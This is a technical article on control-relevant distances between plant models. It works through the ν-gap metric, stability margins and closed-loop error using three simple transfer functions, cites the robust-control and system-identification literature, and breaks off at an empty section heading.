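# Control-relevant distances between models: the ν-gap metric, closed-loop error, and their counterparts for learned world models

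## Why a model that fits the data can still mislead a controller

Control engineers design controllers, devices that keep a physical system behaving as intended, such as a thermostat that holds a room at 20 degrees or a cruise control that holds a car's speed on a hill. They usually tune a controller on a model, a mathematical or learned description of the system, rather than by trial on the system itself, and then apply the result to the real system. A control-relevant distance measures how differently two models, or a model and the real system, behave once a controller acts on them. The more familiar test of a model is how closely its predictions match recorded data. A model can do well on one test and badly on the other, even when the system is simple enough to work out by hand.

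### Plants, feedback and frequency response

Engineers call the real system the *plant*. It has an input u, such as a throttle position, and an output y, such as a speed. In *open loop*, someone fixes the input in advance and watches the output. In *closed loop*, a *controller* computes the input from the difference between a reference r, which is the desired output, and the measured output. This arrangement is called feedback. Åström and Murray (2008) warn in *Feedback Systems* that simple causal reasoning works poorly here because the plant and controller influence each other, so they have to be analysed together.

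A plant is linear if its response to a sum of inputs is the sum of its responses to each. When a sinusoidal input drives a stable linear plant, the output settles into a sinusoid of the same frequency with a different amplitude and phase. The *transfer function* G(s), evaluated at s = iω, gives both changes, where ω is the frequency in radians per second. The magnitude |G(iω)| is the gain, and the angle of G(iω) is the phase shift. The values of G(iω) over all ω make up the *frequency response*.

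The *poles* of G are the values of s at which its denominator is zero. A pole p contributes a motion e^(pt), which dies out if the real part of p is negative and grows if it is positive. A plant is *stable* when all its poles have negative real parts. The *H∞ norm* of a stable plant is its peak gain over all frequencies, ‖G‖∞ = sup |G(iω)|.

For the closed loop, write y = Gu and u = C(r − y), where C is the controller's transfer function, and eliminate u. The result is

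y = GC/(1 + GC) · r.

The magnitude of GC is the loop gain. The *sensitivity function* S = 1/(1 + GC) gives the fraction of an output disturbance that remains under feedback, about one percent when GC = 100. The closed-loop poles are the solutions of 1 + GC = 0 and generally differ from the poles of G, so feedback can destabilize a stable plant or stabilize an unstable one.

### Three plants under one controller

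Åström and Murray give two pairs of plants to show how an open-loop comparison goes wrong. JuliaControl's *When are two systems similar?*, a worked example for control software in the Julia programming language, merges the pairs into three plants:

P1 = 100/(s + 1)

P2 = 100/((s + 1)(0.025s + 1)²)

P3 = 100/(s − 1)

The controller is C = 1, which feeds the difference r − y directly into the plant. P1 has a single time constant of one second. P2 is P1 with two additional lags of 0.025 seconds each, which a slow sensor or valve might introduce. P3 is P1 with one sign changed, which moves the pole from −1 to +1.

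A common experiment on a plant is the step test, which switches the input from 0 to 1 and records the output. P1's output climbs smoothly to 100. P2's does the same about a twentieth of a second later, and the two curves never differ by more than about 4.5. JuliaControl adds random noise with a standard deviation of 2 to samples of P1's response and remarks that it would be very difficult to tell from such data which model fits best. This is true when judging by eye but somewhat overstated statistically. The small differences all have the same sign and add up over sixty samples, so a formal test between exactly these two models would usually pick the right one. But an engineer who has just fitted P1 and sees a good match has little reason to consider P2.

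Now close the loop. For P1 the equation 1 + P1 = 0 becomes s + 101 = 0, so the closed loop has one pole, at −101, and settles about a hundred times faster than the plant alone. For P2 the equation is

(s + 1)(0.025s + 1)² + 100 = 0,

which, after expansion and multiplication by 1600, turns into

s³ + 81s² + 1680s + 161,600 = 0.

The Routh test checks the stability of such a polynomial without solving for its roots. All roots of s³ + a₂s² + a₁s + a₀ have negative real parts exactly when the coefficients are positive and a₂a₁ is greater than a₀. Here a₂a₁ = 81 × 1680 = 136,080, which is less than a₀ = 161,600, so the loop is unstable. Numerically, the roots are near −83.9 and 1.5 ± 43.9i, so the output oscillates about seven times a second and its amplitude doubles roughly every half second.

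P1 and P3, by contrast, are very different in open loop, where P3's step response grows exponentially. In closed loop, the equation 1 + P3 = 0 gives s + 99 = 0, a single pole at −99. The closed-loop step responses of P1 and P3 settle at 0.99 and 1.01 and are hard to tell apart on a plot.

The H∞ norm of the open-loop difference is also misleading. JuliaControl computes it as 4.84 for P1 − P2, which is small beside a gain of 100, and as infinite for P1 − P3. The norm therefore ranks replacing P1 with P3, which is harmless in closed loop, as worse than replacing it with P2, which makes the loop unstable. Frank (2018) works through the same two pairs in *Control Theory Tutorial* and concludes that the open-loop responses of a set of plants cannot show how variation among them affects a feedback loop.

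### Where in frequency the error matters

One identity, which Åström and Murray set as an exercise, accounts for both cases. Let T(P, C) = PC/(1 + PC) be the closed loop of plant P and controller C. For two plants P and P′,

T(P, C) − T(P′, C) = (P − P′)C / ((1 + PC)(1 + P′C)).

The closed-loop difference is the open-loop difference multiplied by C and divided by two factors that are large where the loop gain is large. At zero frequency, P1 is 100 and P3 is −100, so the open-loop difference is 200. The two factors are 101 and −99, so the closed-loop difference has a magnitude of only 0.02.

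For P1 and P2, the open-loop difference peaks at 4.84 near 5.5 radians per second. The loop gain there is still about 18, so the division reduces the difference to about 0.015. At 41 radians per second the open-loop difference is only 2.7, but this is where the damage occurs. The two extra lags bring the phase of P2 to −180 degrees, and its value is −1.19, so 1 + P2 is only −0.19. A ripple at this frequency comes out of the plant inverted, the subtraction r − y inverts it again, and it re-enters the plant in phase with the original ripple and 1.19 times as large. P1 shifts the phase by at most 90 degrees, so no ripple can reinforce itself in this way.

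The loop gain falls to 1 at the *crossover frequency*, about 45 radians per second for P2. Feedback suppresses model error well below this frequency, and well above it the loop passes so little signal that the error hardly matters for stability. Near crossover, 1 + GC can come close to zero, and a modest error in gain or phase can make the loop unstable. Åström and Murray show that if the model's loop is stable and the difference between plant and model is a stable system, the true loop is stable as long as the relative error stays below 1/|T(iω)| at every frequency, where T is the closed loop of model and controller. For a car's cruise control, they find that the smallest permissible relative error is 87 percent, at 0.35 radians per second, and that 510 percent is permissible at 5 radians per second. They infer that the fast dynamics of the transmission do not matter for that design. They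 make an exception for plants with many resonant peaks, whose gain can be large again at high frequencies.

With P1 as the model, P2's relative error exceeds this bound only between about 33 and 55 radians per second. At 41 radians per second, the error is 112 percent and the bound is 109 percent. A step test is poor at revealing this because a step has most of its energy at low frequencies. Models also tend to be weak in this region. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Lectures on Dynamic Systems* notes that models are commonly quite accurate at low frequencies and worse at high ones, partly because identifying the fast effects takes more effort than the required performance seemed to justify. A designer who raises the controller gain to get a faster response moves the crossover up towards those frequencies.

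The bound has a weakness that P3 exposes. The relative error between P1 and P3 is 200 percent at zero frequency, and their difference is not a stable system, so the bound offers no assurance at all for a loop that in fact works very well. The trouble lies in describing the error as something added to the model. One can also write

P3 = P1/(1 − 0.02·P1),

that is, as P1 with a small feedback path of strength 0.02 around it. Åström and Murray list a separate stability condition for errors of this form, and P3 meets it with a factor of fifty to spare. The feedback description is of no use for P2, because the path one would need grows without limit as the frequency rises. So the size of a model error depends on the form in which one chooses to write it, and a distance that is to serve for feedback in general cannot be tied to just one of these forms.

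### For which controllers, and in what respect?

P3 is a good substitute for P1 and P2 is a bad one when C = 1, but this changes with other constant gains. The table lists, for three gains, the closed-loop pole or pair of poles with the largest real part, which determines stability.

| Controller | P1 | P2 | P3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| C = 0.005 | −1.5 (stable) | −1.5 (stable) | +0.5 (unstable) |
| C = 0.2 | −21 (stable) | −9.1 ± 21.3i (stable) | −19 (stable) |
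| C = 1 | −101 (stable) | +1.5 ± 43.9i (unstable) | −99 (stable) |

Any positive gain stabilizes P1. P2 needs a gain below 0.84, and P3 needs one above 0.01. An engineer who uses a positive gain below 0.01 can safely treat P2 as P1, but treating P3 as P1 would give an unstable loop. So before using a distance between models, we need to know which controllers it covers: one particular controller, every controller with enough stability margin, or some other class. Gevers, in *Identification and Validation for Robust Control*, says the problem is difficult because the controller that matters has not been designed when the engineer builds the model, and will depend on that model. He also notes that a controller optimal for a model may destabilize a plant very close to that model, so a good design procedure does not by itself prevent instability.

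A model that correctly predicts stability can still be wrong about performance or about whether the controller will respect a constraint. With C = 0.2, for example, the loops with P1 and P2 are both stable. On P1 the output rises to 0.95 without overshooting. On P2, by direct calculation, it peaks at 1.18 before settling at the same 0.95. JuliaControl calls this response reasonably well damped, and for many purposes it is. But if the output were a pressure that must never exceed 1.1, a controller that met the limit on the model would break it on the real plant. The peak might have little effect on a performance measure that averages over the whole response, but it alone determines whether a constraint on the maximum is met.

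These questions grew out of a split within control engineering. In the early 1980s, robust control, the design of controllers that must work for every plant in a stated set, gained tractable mathematics for model error, mostly as a bound at each frequency. System identification, the estimation of models from measured data, did not supply such bounds. Its standard method, prediction error identification, picks the parameters whose predictions fit the data best, and the models were checked in other ways, such as testing whether the leftover errors looked like pure noise. In *Model validation for control and controller validation*, Gevers, Bombois and colleagues (2002) recall a "huge gap" between the two disciplines at the end of the 1980s, which a 1992 workshop in Santa Barbara made evident. Reliable formulae existed for the error caused by measurement noise, provided the model's structure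 was rich enough to represent the plant. The error from a structure too simple for the plant was hard to estimate, and this is the error that comes from using P1 for P2. Some researchers turned to worst-case identification methods, which gave a bound at each frequency but relied on prior assumptions that are difficult to check. Gevers and colleagues observe that these methods also typically gave needlessly large sets. In 1993 Vinnicombe's ν-gap appeared, a distance on a scale from 0 to 1 that JuliaControl evaluates at 0.02 for P1 and P3 and at 0.89 for P1 and P2.

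## The ν-gap metric, worked on three simple plants

Glenn Vinnicombe's ν-gap assigns a number from 0 to 1 to each pair of linear plants. If a controller stabilizes one plant with a margin larger than that number, it also stabilizes the other. The ν-gap grew out of two older distances, the gap metric and the graph metric, which compare the signals that two plants can produce instead of subtracting one transfer function from the other.

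### From the gap to the ν-gap

P1 is the differential equation y′ + y = 100u, where y′ is the rate of change of y, and P3 is y′ − y = 100u. To produce the same output y, P1 needs the input (y′ + y)/100 and P3 needs (y′ − y)/100. These inputs differ by 0.02y, or two percent of the output. A step test doesn't show this similarity because it applies the same constant input to both plants, and their outputs then diverge.

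The *graph* of a plant is the set of all input-output pairs (u, y) that satisfy its equation and have finite energy, meaning that the squares of both signals have finite integrals over time. Most inputs make the output of an unstable plant grow forever, so its graph contains only the pairs whose input keeps the output's energy finite. In 1980 George Zames and Ahmed El-Sakkary proposed measuring the distance between two plants by the *gap* between their graphs, a measure mathematicians had used for linear operators since the 1940s. The gap is ‖Π₁ − Π₂‖, where Π₁ and Π₂ are the orthogonal projections onto the two graphs. When the gap is less than 1, it equals the sine of the largest angle between the graphs.

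This distance works for stable and unstable plants alike because every plant here can be written as a ratio of two stable transfer functions, P = N/M. One can scale N and M so that |N|² + |M|² = 1 at every frequency, and engineers then call the pair a *normalized coprime factorization*. For P1 and P3, N is the same:

N = 100/(s + √10001).

The denominators are

M₁ = (s + 1)/(s + √10001) and M₃ = (s − 1)/(s + √10001).

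P1 and P3 differ only in the denominator factor M, by 2/(s + √10001), which never exceeds 0.02 in magnitude. Young (1998), in *Some Function-Theoretic Issues in Feedback Stabilisation*, recounts a 1990 result of Tryphon Georgiou and Malcolm Smith that, for small radii, the plants within a given gap of P are exactly those obtained by changing N and M by less than that amount. P3 is therefore a small perturbation of P1 in the gap metric.

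Mathukumalli Vidyasagar's 1984 graph metric gives somewhat different distances from the gap metric, but the same sequences of plants converge under both. Lanzon and Papageorgiou (2009), in *Distance Measures for Uncertain Linear Systems*, credit Vidyasagar with the idea of a distance between systems, though the conference paper by Zames and El-Sakkary is four years older. Vidyasagar's more lasting contribution was an argument that this is the right notion of convergence. A sequence of plants converges to P exactly when every controller that stabilizes P eventually stabilizes the plants in the sequence and the closed loops converge as well. Any coarser notion of convergence would lose this guarantee for some controller that stabilizes P. Cantoni and Vinnicombe (2002), in *Linear feedback systems and the graph topology*, later proved the corresponding result for general linear systems without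 assuming that a coprime factorization exists.

Agreement on convergence does not determine how far apart two given plants are. The gap is also awkward to compute, because it requires solving an optimization problem over stable transfer functions. The closely related L2-gap is much easier to compute, because it uses signals that extend over all past and future time and reduces to a formula that can be evaluated separately at each frequency. But the L2-gap between a stable plant and an unstable one can be arbitrarily small even when no reasonable controller would suit both. Vinnicombe fixed this between 1991 and 1993 by adding a counting condition, and he wrote a book on the theory, *Uncertainty and Feedback* (2001). Lanzon and Papageorgiou trace the idea behind the fix to Keith Glover. The usual theory required the model error to be a stable system, but Glover showed in 1984 that a small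 error need not be stable if the number of unstable poles is correct.

### Distance on a sphere

Vinnicombe's formula starts from the *chordal distance* between two frequency responses. At frequency ω it is

κ(ω) = |G1 − G2| / (√(1 + |G1|²) · √(1 + |G2|²)),

with G1 and G2 evaluated at iω. The ν-gap, written δν(G1, G2), is the largest value of κ over all frequencies if the two plants meet the winding-number condition described below, and 1 if they do not.

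The formula describes distances on a sphere of diameter 1 that rests on the complex plane at the origin. A straight line from the top of the sphere to a point G in the plane crosses the surface at one other point, which represents G. Zero gain sits at the bottom, infinite gain at the top, and all values of magnitude 1 on the equator. Sala (2022), in *ν-gap metric*, shows with elementary geometry that κ is the length of the chord between the points that represent G1 and G2. The largest possible distance is 1, between points at opposite ends of a diameter.

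The projection compresses differences between large gains. At zero frequency, P1 = 100 and P3 = −100 lie 200 apart in the plane, but both are close to the top of the sphere. For this pair

κ(ω) = 200/(10001 + ω²),

which is largest at ω = 0, where it is 0.02. For P1 and P2 the chordal distance is almost nothing at low frequencies and peaks at 0.89 near 66 radians per second. There P1 has a magnitude of 1.5 and a phase of −89 degrees, while P2 has a magnitude of 0.4 and a phase of −206 degrees. The two values are only 1.75 apart in the plane, but because their magnitudes are near 1, they land on almost opposite sides of the sphere. The peak lies in the crossover region, where model error does the most harm.

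### Why the winding-number condition is needed

Consider the family of pairs k/(s + 1) and k/(s − 1). For k = 100 these are P1 and P3. The chordal distance between the members of a pair is

κ(ω) = 2k/(1 + k² + ω²),

and its maximum, 2k/(1 + k²), stays the same if we replace k by 1/k. So the maximum is 0.02 for k = 100 and also for k = 0.01. In feedback the two cases could hardly be more different. With k = 100, a gain of 1 stabilizes both plants. With k = 0.01, a gain of 1 leaves the unstable plant's pole at 0.99, almost where it was, and only a gain above 100 stabilizes it. The stable plant needs no controller at all. This is the failure of the L2-gap in miniature.

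The difference is visible on the sphere if we move the pole gradually from −1 to 1 and track the plant's value at zero frequency. With k = 100, the value starts at 100, grows to infinity as the pole reaches zero, and returns from minus infinity to −100. On the sphere, this is a short path over the top that stays within 0.02 of its starting point. With k = 0.01, the value starts at 0.01, near the bottom, climbs one side of the sphere, passes over the top and descends the other side to −0.01, so the path goes almost all the way round even though its endpoints are close. On the way it passes through −100, directly opposite 0.01, where the chordal distance is 1. Guerrero, Sandberg and Rojas (2026), in *Data-Driven Estimation of Vinnicombe metric*, explain that the condition rules out pairs that look close when every continuous path from one to the other has to pass through a plant at distance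 1.

Checking the condition means counting zeros. Define

f₁(s) = 1 + G1(s)G1(−s) and f₂(s) = 1 + G2(s)G1(−s).

The plants pass if f₂ has no zero on the imaginary axis and the two functions have the same number of zeros in the right half-plane. Engineers can get the same count from how many times the curve of f₂ encircles the origin, which explains the name. For P1 and P3, f₁ has zeros at about ±100, and f₂ at 101 and −99. Each has one zero in the right half-plane, so the pair passes. For k = 0.01, f₁ has one zero in the right half-plane, near 1, but f₂ has two, at 0.99 and 1.01, so the pair fails and its ν-gap is 1. P1 and P2 pass with one zero each, so their ν-gap is the peak of 0.89.

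Sala tells students that the condition is neither intuitive nor very important in robust control practice, though mathematical correctness depends on it. That may be true for many well-chosen pairs, but omitting the condition for the low-gain pair would change the distance from 1 to 0.02. Brinsmead (2002) points out that the condition is inherently a linear concept, so a version of the ν-gap for nonlinear plants needs a replacement for it.

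### The margin and the theorem

The ν-gap is useful because of its link to the *stability margin* b(G,C). Two disturbances act on the loop: one adds to the plant's input and the other, which can represent sensor noise, adds to the measured output. Each affects both the plant's input and its output, so there are four closed-loop responses in all. They form a 2 × 2 matrix. If the loop is stable, b is the inverse of the matrix's largest gain over all frequencies. If any of the four responses is unstable, b is 0. Including all four is a precaution, because an instability can hide inside the loop while the response from reference to output still looks healthy. For plants with one input and one output the definition reduces to

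b(G,C) = min over ω of |1 + GC| / (√(1 + |G|²) · √(1 + |C|²))

when the loop is stable. (The minimum may be a limiting value as the frequency goes to infinity.)

Comparing this with the formula for κ shows that the margin b is the smallest chordal distance, over all frequencies, between G and the point −1/C on the same sphere. When the two points coincide at some frequency, 1 + GC is zero there and the loop is on the verge of instability. If another plant is closer to G than b at every frequency, it cannot reach −1/C either. The winding-number condition then ensures that no closed-loop pole has moved into the right half-plane.

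Vinnicombe's theorem makes this picture exact. Let G be the model and let β be a positive number below the largest margin that any controller achieves on G.

- A given controller C stabilizes every plant within ν-gap β of G if and only if b(G,C) is greater than β.
- A given plant G′ is stable with every controller whose margin on G exceeds β if and only if δν(G,G′) is at most β.

The "if" parts provide the safety guarantee. The "only if" parts show that the guarantee cannot cover more plants without further information, because if a plant lies farther away than β, some controller with a margin above β fails on it. According to Young, this makes the ν-gap the smallest metric that can support such a theorem, so no other metric certifies more plants from the margin alone. The ν-gap never exceeds the gap metric, and Lanzon and Papageorgiou note that the strong converse does not hold for the gap.

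With C = 1, P1 has a margin of 1/√2, or about 0.707. This is far above 0.02, so the theorem guarantees that the same controller stabilizes P3, a conclusion that the additive and relative error bounds could not reach. The example also shows how exact the theorem can be. For a constant gain c of up to about 1, the formula for the margin gives

b(P1,c) = (1 + 100c) / (√10001 · √(1 + c²)).

At c = 0.01 this equals 200/10001, the ν-gap between P1 and P3. P3's loop becomes unstable when the gain drops below 0.01. At that gain, −1/C is −100, the point on the sphere that P3 occupies at zero frequency.

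At high gains the margin falls again, dropping below 0.02 when c is about 50. P3 remains stable at every higher gain, so the theorem is conservative for P3. But other plants about as close to P1 can become unstable. For example, P1 − 0.015 has a ν-gap of 0.015 from P1, and its loop is unstable at a controller gain of 100, where the margin on P1 is only 0.01.

The theorem also has a quantitative form:

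b(G2,C) ≥ b(G1,C) − δν(G1,G2).

Sasane (2010), in *The New ν-Metric Induces the Classical Gap Topology*, gives this bound for a class of plants that includes time delays. The paper also proves that plants with one input and one output converge in the extended ν-gap exactly when they converge in the gap. Young gives a slightly stronger bound for ordinary transfer functions that replaces each quantity with its arcsine. The arcsine converts the length of a chord into the distance along the surface of the sphere.

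For C = 1, P3's margin is at least 0.687 by the simple bound and at least 0.693 by the arcsine bound. The true margin is 0.700. For C = 0.2, P1's margin is 0.206, so the arcsine bound for P3 is 0.186. The true margin is also 0.186. Both bounds apply to the margin b, which does not directly limit overshoot or the peak of any particular signal.

The theorem rightly gives no guarantee for P2 with C = 1. It can't give one with any other controller for P1 either, because the best margin achievable on P1 is 0.711, by a formula that Young quotes from Glover and McFarlane, and P2's distance from P1 is 0.89. Yet a gain of 0.2 stabilizes both plants, with a margin of about 0.15 on P2. The theorem doesn't cover this gain because of the units we chose for the plants.

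### Scaling the plants for the intended loop

Dividing P1 and P3 by 100, which might only be a change in the unit of the input, raises their ν-gap from 0.02 to 1. Their values at zero frequency become 1 and −1, which are opposite points on the equator. To keep the same loop, the controller must change from 1 to 100. The product of plant and controller and the closed-loop poles stay the same, but the margin on P1 falls from 0.707 to 0.01, because b weighs input disturbances against sensor noise in whatever units the engineer uses. After the change, one unit of sensor noise can produce about 100 units of control action.

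The ν-gap depends on units, so the scaling should be chosen to make the plant's gain 1 at the loop's intended crossover frequency. Sala remarks that applications usually need such weights for the value to be meaningful. In our example, an engineer who intends to use a constant gain c can multiply each plant by c and compare the scaled plants, which leaves a controller gain of 1. The table gives the resulting ν-gaps for the three gains considered earlier. The margin b(cP1, 1) is 0.707 in every row.

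| Intended gain c | ν-gap of cP1 and cP2 | Actual loop with P2 | ν-gap of cP1 and cP3 | Actual loop with P3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 0.02 | stable | 1 | unstable |
| 0.2 | 0.52 | stable | 0.10 | stable |
| 1 | 0.89 | unstable | 0.02 | stable |

The distance is below 0.707 in the four stable cases and above it in the two unstable ones. At a gain of 0.2, the weighted comparison gives a guarantee for P2 that the unweighted one did not. The stable and unstable cases separate this cleanly partly because of the gains chosen. For P2, the guarantee ends at a gain of about 0.4, but the loop remains stable up to 0.84. A distance above the margin is therefore a reason to look more closely, but it does not prove that this particular controller will fail.

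Real designs use weights that vary with frequency. In *H∞ loop-shaping*, the engineer multiplies the plant by a weight W that gives it high gain at frequencies where feedback should suppress errors, low gain where the model is poor, and a gain near 1 at the intended crossover. An optimization then finds the controller with the largest margin b on the weighted plant, and the engineer implements it together with W. The engineer can use the ν-gap between weighted plants to determine which substitutions will keep the closed loop stable. Lanzon and Papageorgiou note that several experimental controllers used the work of Georgiou and Smith and of Vinnicombe, and that two of them flew successfully on a Harrier, a vertical-takeoff jet.

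Weighting makes the distance depend on W, and so on a preliminary idea of the controller. Two engineers with different bandwidths in mind can correctly compute different ν-gaps for the same pair of plants. This circularity is limited because the weight fixes only the rough shape of the loop. The theorem still covers every controller with enough margin on the weighted plant, including controllers not yet designed.

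### What the single number leaves out

The ν-gap cannot rank mismatches between plants once they reach distance 1. At a gain of 0.0099, just short of what P3 needs, P3's output takes more than a minute to double, while at 0.005 it doubles in about 1.4 seconds. The distance from P1 to P3 is 1 with weights set to either gain. This doesn't matter for deciding whether a guarantee exists, because every distance above the best achievable margin gives the same answer. It matters more if someone uses the ν-gap as a score for improving a bad model step by step, since changes to the model may not change the score.

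Another complaint is that the ν-gap guards against too many controllers. By the converse theorem, a plant beyond distance β fails with some controller whose margin exceeds β. But this may be a complicated controller that nobody would build, and an engineer who will only use a constant gain doesn't need protection against it. The ν-gap is meant for the stage when the controller is still unknown, however, and a guarantee for a whole class of controllers is then worth some caution. Once the controller is known, one can compare the chordal distance with the margin at each frequency, instead of comparing the largest distance with the smallest margin. This test is less demanding because those two extremes may occur at different frequencies. A good controller can still fail it. For the unweighted P1 and P2, a gain of 0.2 fails near 30 radians per second, where the distance is 0.42 and the local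 margin is 0.34.

### Other forms of model error

Using the ν-gap also means describing model error in one particular way, in which the numerator N and denominator M may both change. This description is versatile, which is why it handles P3 so well. Lanzon and Papageorgiou object that using such a general description for a more specific error, such as one confined to low frequencies, makes the set of possible plants larger than necessary.

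Papageorgiou and Lanzon's alternative, in *Distance Measures, Robust Stability Conditions and Robust Performance Guarantees*, lets the engineer choose how an error Δ enters the model. The distance from the model to another plant is then the size of the smallest Δ that turns the model into that plant. The matching margin is the inverse of the largest gain that the closed loop presents to Δ. If the distance is below the margin, the same controller stabilizes the other plant exactly when a counting condition similar to Vinnicombe's holds. When Δ enters through the model's numerator and denominator, the distance is the ν-gap.

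Applied to our plants with C = 1, the procedure gives the following values.

| How the error enters | Distance from P1 to P3 | Distance from P1 to P2 | Margin with C = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Added to the plant: G + Δ | 200 | 4.84 | 1.00 |
| As a relative error: G(1 + Δ) | 2 | 1.15 | 1.01 |
| As a feedback path: G/(1 − ΔG) | 0.02 | infinite | 1.01 |
| In numerator and denominator (ν-gap) | 0.02 | 0.89 | 0.707 |

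Only the last two descriptions cover P3. The feedback-path description does so with a factor of fifty to spare and the ν-gap with a factor of about 35, so the more general description gives up little margin here. None of the four covers P2, which is the correct result. Some of these distances are not symmetric. Relative error, for example, is different when measured from P2 instead of P1. Lanzon and Papageorgiou do not regard this as a limitation, because in robust control one normally measures from a chosen model anyway.

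They also propose using the distances to choose the design model. An engineer designing a flight controller typically receives several models of the aircraft for each flight condition, with different weights and centres of gravity, and uses experience to pick one as the basis for the design. The engineer could instead look for the model and error description that give the smallest family containing all the other models. Gevers and colleagues extend the ν-gap from the distance between two plants to the distance between a model and an uncertainty set.

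A tailored distance can be useful for lightly damped plants. Lanzon and Papageorgiou use the example of a booster rocket whose body bends in flight. Its bending modes have damping ratios of 0.01, so each produces a resonance peak only about two percent wide in frequency. If the real frequency differs from the model's by five percent, the peak moves by more than its own width, and the frequency responses differ sharply near it. Their simplified model of this problem has two inputs and two outputs, with a pair of lightly damped zeros at 0.4 radians per second and a pair of lightly damped poles at 4 radians per second. To perturb the plant, they raise the zeros' frequency by five percent and lower the poles' frequency by five percent.

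Their controller stabilizes both plants, but its margin on the model is too small for the ν-gap theorem to guarantee this. They then drop the requirement that N and M be normalized and choose the factorization that gives the least conservative test for their controller. With that factorization, the theorem does guarantee stability, and the set of plants it covers includes every plant the ν-gap would have certified. The improvement comes from using knowledge of the controller, so the resulting number describes the two plants under that controller only and must be recalculated for another.

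## Closed-loop error under one fixed controller

An engineer who has chosen a controller can compare a model with the plant by connecting the controller to each and subtracting one closed loop from the other. The size of the difference is the *closed-loop error*. It applies only to that controller, whereas the ν-gap covers a whole class of controllers, but it bounds how much worse the controller can perform on the plant than on the model.

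### The error and its link to the ν-gap

Let G be the plant, Ĝ the model and C the controller. The margin b came from a matrix of four closed-loop responses. If the two inputs are the reference and a disturbance at the plant's input, and the two outputs are the plant's output and input, the matrix is

T(G,C) = 1/(1 + GC) × [ GC, G ; C, 1 ],

where the semicolon separates the rows. (Earlier, T stood for the first entry alone. That entry, GC/(1 + GC), is the response from reference to output, or *complementary sensitivity*.) The closed-loop error is ‖T(G,C) − T(Ĝ,C)‖∞, the largest gain of the difference over all frequencies and all combinations of the two inputs. Some responses usually matter more than others, so Gevers multiplies the difference on each side by weights that express the control specification.

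Both loops have to be stable. With C = 1, the loop with P2 is unstable, so the closed-loop error is infinite. A program that only scans frequencies would instead report about 13, the largest difference between the complementary sensitivities of P1 and P2 at any frequency.

By the identity that earlier explained why P3 can replace P1, the error in the complementary sensitivity is (G − Ĝ)·C·S·Ŝ, where S and Ŝ are the sensitivities of the loops with G and Ĝ. The other three entries have the same form, with C replaced by 1, −C² or −C. Taken together, the four have a largest gain at frequency ω of

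|G − Ĝ| · (1 + |C|²) · |S| · |Ŝ|.

Multiplying and dividing by √(1 + |G|²)·√(1 + |Ĝ|²) turns this into κ/(ρ·ρ̂), where κ is the chordal distance between plant and model at that frequency, and ρ and ρ̂ are the local margins of the two loops, whose minima over frequency are b(G,C) and b(Ĝ,C). A local margin is never above 1 or below b. It follows that

δν(G,Ĝ) ≤ ‖T(G,C) − T(Ĝ,C)‖∞ ≤ δν(G,Ĝ) / (b(G,C)·b(Ĝ,C)),

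a result that Gevers states for plants whose ν-gap is below 1. A small ν-gap therefore guarantees a small closed-loop error for any controller with good margins on both plants. In the other direction, a small closed-loop error under even one controller proves that the ν-gap is small.

| Plants and controller | ν-gap | Closed-loop error | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| P1 and P3, C = 1 | 0.0200 | 0.0400 | 0.0404 |
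| P1 and P2, C = 0.2 | 0.89 | 5.3 | 28 |
| 0.2·P1 and 0.2·P2, C = 1 | 0.52 | 2.05 | 2.18 |

In the first row the error is twice the 0.02 found earlier for the complementary sensitivity, because the error now includes all four responses. The second and third rows describe the same physical loops in different units. In the original units the upper bound is too high by a factor of five, mainly because the chordal distance peaks at a much higher frequency than the one where the margins are smallest. Scaling the plants for the intended gain brings the two frequencies closer, and the bound becomes nearly exact.

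The lower bound helps answer a complaint about the ν-gap. In *Is the ν-Gap Metric Useful for Industrial Applications?*, Christen compares 1/(s + 0.1) with (s + 0.00001)/((s + 0.1)(s + 0.01)). Their ν-gap is at least 0.98, too large to give any guarantee, yet a controller with gain 1 gives both plants the same margin of about 0.71. Christen concludes that nothing follows from a large ν-gap and recommends designing a controller for the nominal model and then checking it on every other model. This advice is sound for stability. By direct calculation, however, the first loop brings the output to 91 percent of a constant reference and the second to 1 percent, and the closed-loop error is about 1.8. The large ν-gap reflects this difference in behaviour, which the margin doesn't measure.

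### From designed to achieved performance

Suppose the engineer measures performance by J(G,C) = ‖Wl·T(G,C)·Wr‖, where Wl and Wr are the weights and a small value is good. The design procedure makes J(Ĝ,C) small, but the plant delivers J(G,C). Ruud Schrama related the two in *Accurate identification for control*, a 1992 paper in Bosgra and Van den Hof (1992), *Selected Topics in Identification, Modelling and Control*. By the triangle inequality,

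J(Ĝ,C) − E ≤ J(G,C) ≤ J(Ĝ,C) + E,

where E is the closed-loop error with the same weights and norm. The achieved cost can therefore differ from the designed cost by no more than E.

Suppose performance is measured by the peak of the complementary sensitivity. For P1 and P3 with C = 1, the designed and achieved peaks differ by exactly E, so the inequality holds with equality. With C = 0.2, the designed peak on P1 is 0.95 and the achieved peak on P2 is 1.26. E is 1.02, so the inequality would allow an achieved peak as high as 1.97. It is loose here because much of the error is a phase shift, which changes the difference between two responses more than their magnitudes.

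A good model for a given controller is one that makes E small. E depends on the plant, which is unknown, but engineers can run experiments on the plant's closed loop. An engineer can excite the reference, record the output, and pick the model whose simulated closed loop fits best. Ljung shows in *Identification, Model Validation and Control* that, with enough data, this procedure minimizes an average over frequency of |G − Ĝ|²·|S|²·|Ŝ|², weighted by the power of the reference signal. The two sensitivities enter automatically and shift the fit towards the frequencies where model error matters. The procedure minimizes a mean square instead of a peak, and Ljung warns that it requires exact knowledge of the controller. Gevers reports that industry adopted such schemes quickly because process engineers prefer collecting data in normal operation to opening the loop. *Identification and control*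 (1995), by Van den Hof and Schrama, surveys the issues that closed-loop data raise.

In an example from Schrama's paper, the plant is ninth-order, meaning its transfer function has nine poles, and the models are limited to fifth order. The first model comes from open-loop data and is indistinguishable from the plant wherever the plant's gain is high. Schrama then repeats a cycle of designing a controller from the current model, running it on the plant, and fitting a new model to the closed loop. The performance target may rise slightly each round. After 19 rounds, the model matches the plant only between 1 and 2 radians per second. Although it is the worst open-loop match, it is the best model for design, and its controller performs almost exactly like one designed from the plant itself. A controller designed from the first model for the same level of performance would have made the loop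 unstable.

Ljung revisits this plant with simulated, low-noise data and reaches a different conclusion. A ninth-order model is the first to pass his validation tests on the full data, but a fourth-order model passes when he filters the data to a band around the plant's second resonance. He argues that new experiments are necessary when random error is too large in the band that matters, but not when the model's only fault is being too simple, because one can then reweight the old data. He also sees no reason to discard earlier data, or to go without a fully validated model when one is available. His argument is persuasive if the first experiment excited the plant well near the future crossover frequency. If it didn't, no filter can recover the missing information, and running the plant under successively better controllers is one way to obtain it.

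### Judging a set of models by its worst member

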